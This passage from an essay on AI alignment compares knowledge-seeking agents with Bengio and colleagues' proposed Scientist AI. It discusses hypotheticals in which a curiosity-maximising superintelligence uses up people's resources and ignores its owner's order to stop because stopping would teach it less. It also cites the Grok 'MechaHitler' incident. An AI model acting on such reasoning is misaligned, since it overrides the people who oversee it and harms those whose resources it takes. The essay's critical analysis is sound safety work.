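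The objection about resources applies to both. *More on Some of the Plans We Critiqued in the Book*, an online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that a superintelligence that cared about truth above all else would be lethal, because happy, free people are "not a particularly efficient use of resources" for finding truths. This claim is too strong for an agent with little left to learn and something to lose, but it follows from the utility function of a powerful agent that can still learn more by using people's resources.

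Alexander also doubts that anyone could build such an agent deliberately, and the supplement expresses the same doubt. Training rewards behaviour that looks curious, but many different goals would produce that behaviour in training and lead to different behaviour later. The supplement cites xAI's chatbot Grok, which called itself "MechaHitler" after receiving instructions not to avoid well-supported politically incorrect claims. The incident illustrates how hard it is to control a model through instructions, but it is little evidence of what an agent with Orseau's utility would do.

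Alexander advises building an AI that follows orders. Its owner could then tell it to be curious, and tell it to stop if it began to vivisect people. An agent built to seek knowledge above all would have no reason to obey the order to stop, because stopping would teach it less.

### Explaining the world without acting in it

Bengio and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, propose Scientist AI, a system that would explain the world without having goals in it. It combines a world model, which generates theories that could explain the data, with an inference machine, which uses those theories to answer questions. Both keep track of their uncertainty so that the system doesn't give overconfident answers. Bengio and colleagues suggest using it to speed up research and as a guardrail that checks the actions of other AI systems.

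Like a knowledge-seeking agent, this design weighs many explanations and updates them on evidence, but it has no step that picks the action with the highest expected information gain. In that respect, it is closer to Solomonoff's predictor than to AIXI.

In the key example, a system of this kind would learn 1 bit per step from the data it received and would not try to enter the laboratory. It could still tell its users that the laboratory would yield 2 bits per step, and they would decide whether to fetch the key and whether to ask its owner first.

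Researchers would work somewhat more slowly this way, since a person would have to approve and carry out each experiment. They would also have to judge the experiments by more than their information value. If they asked the system only which experiment would settle the question about the village, it could correctly answer that they should close the well.
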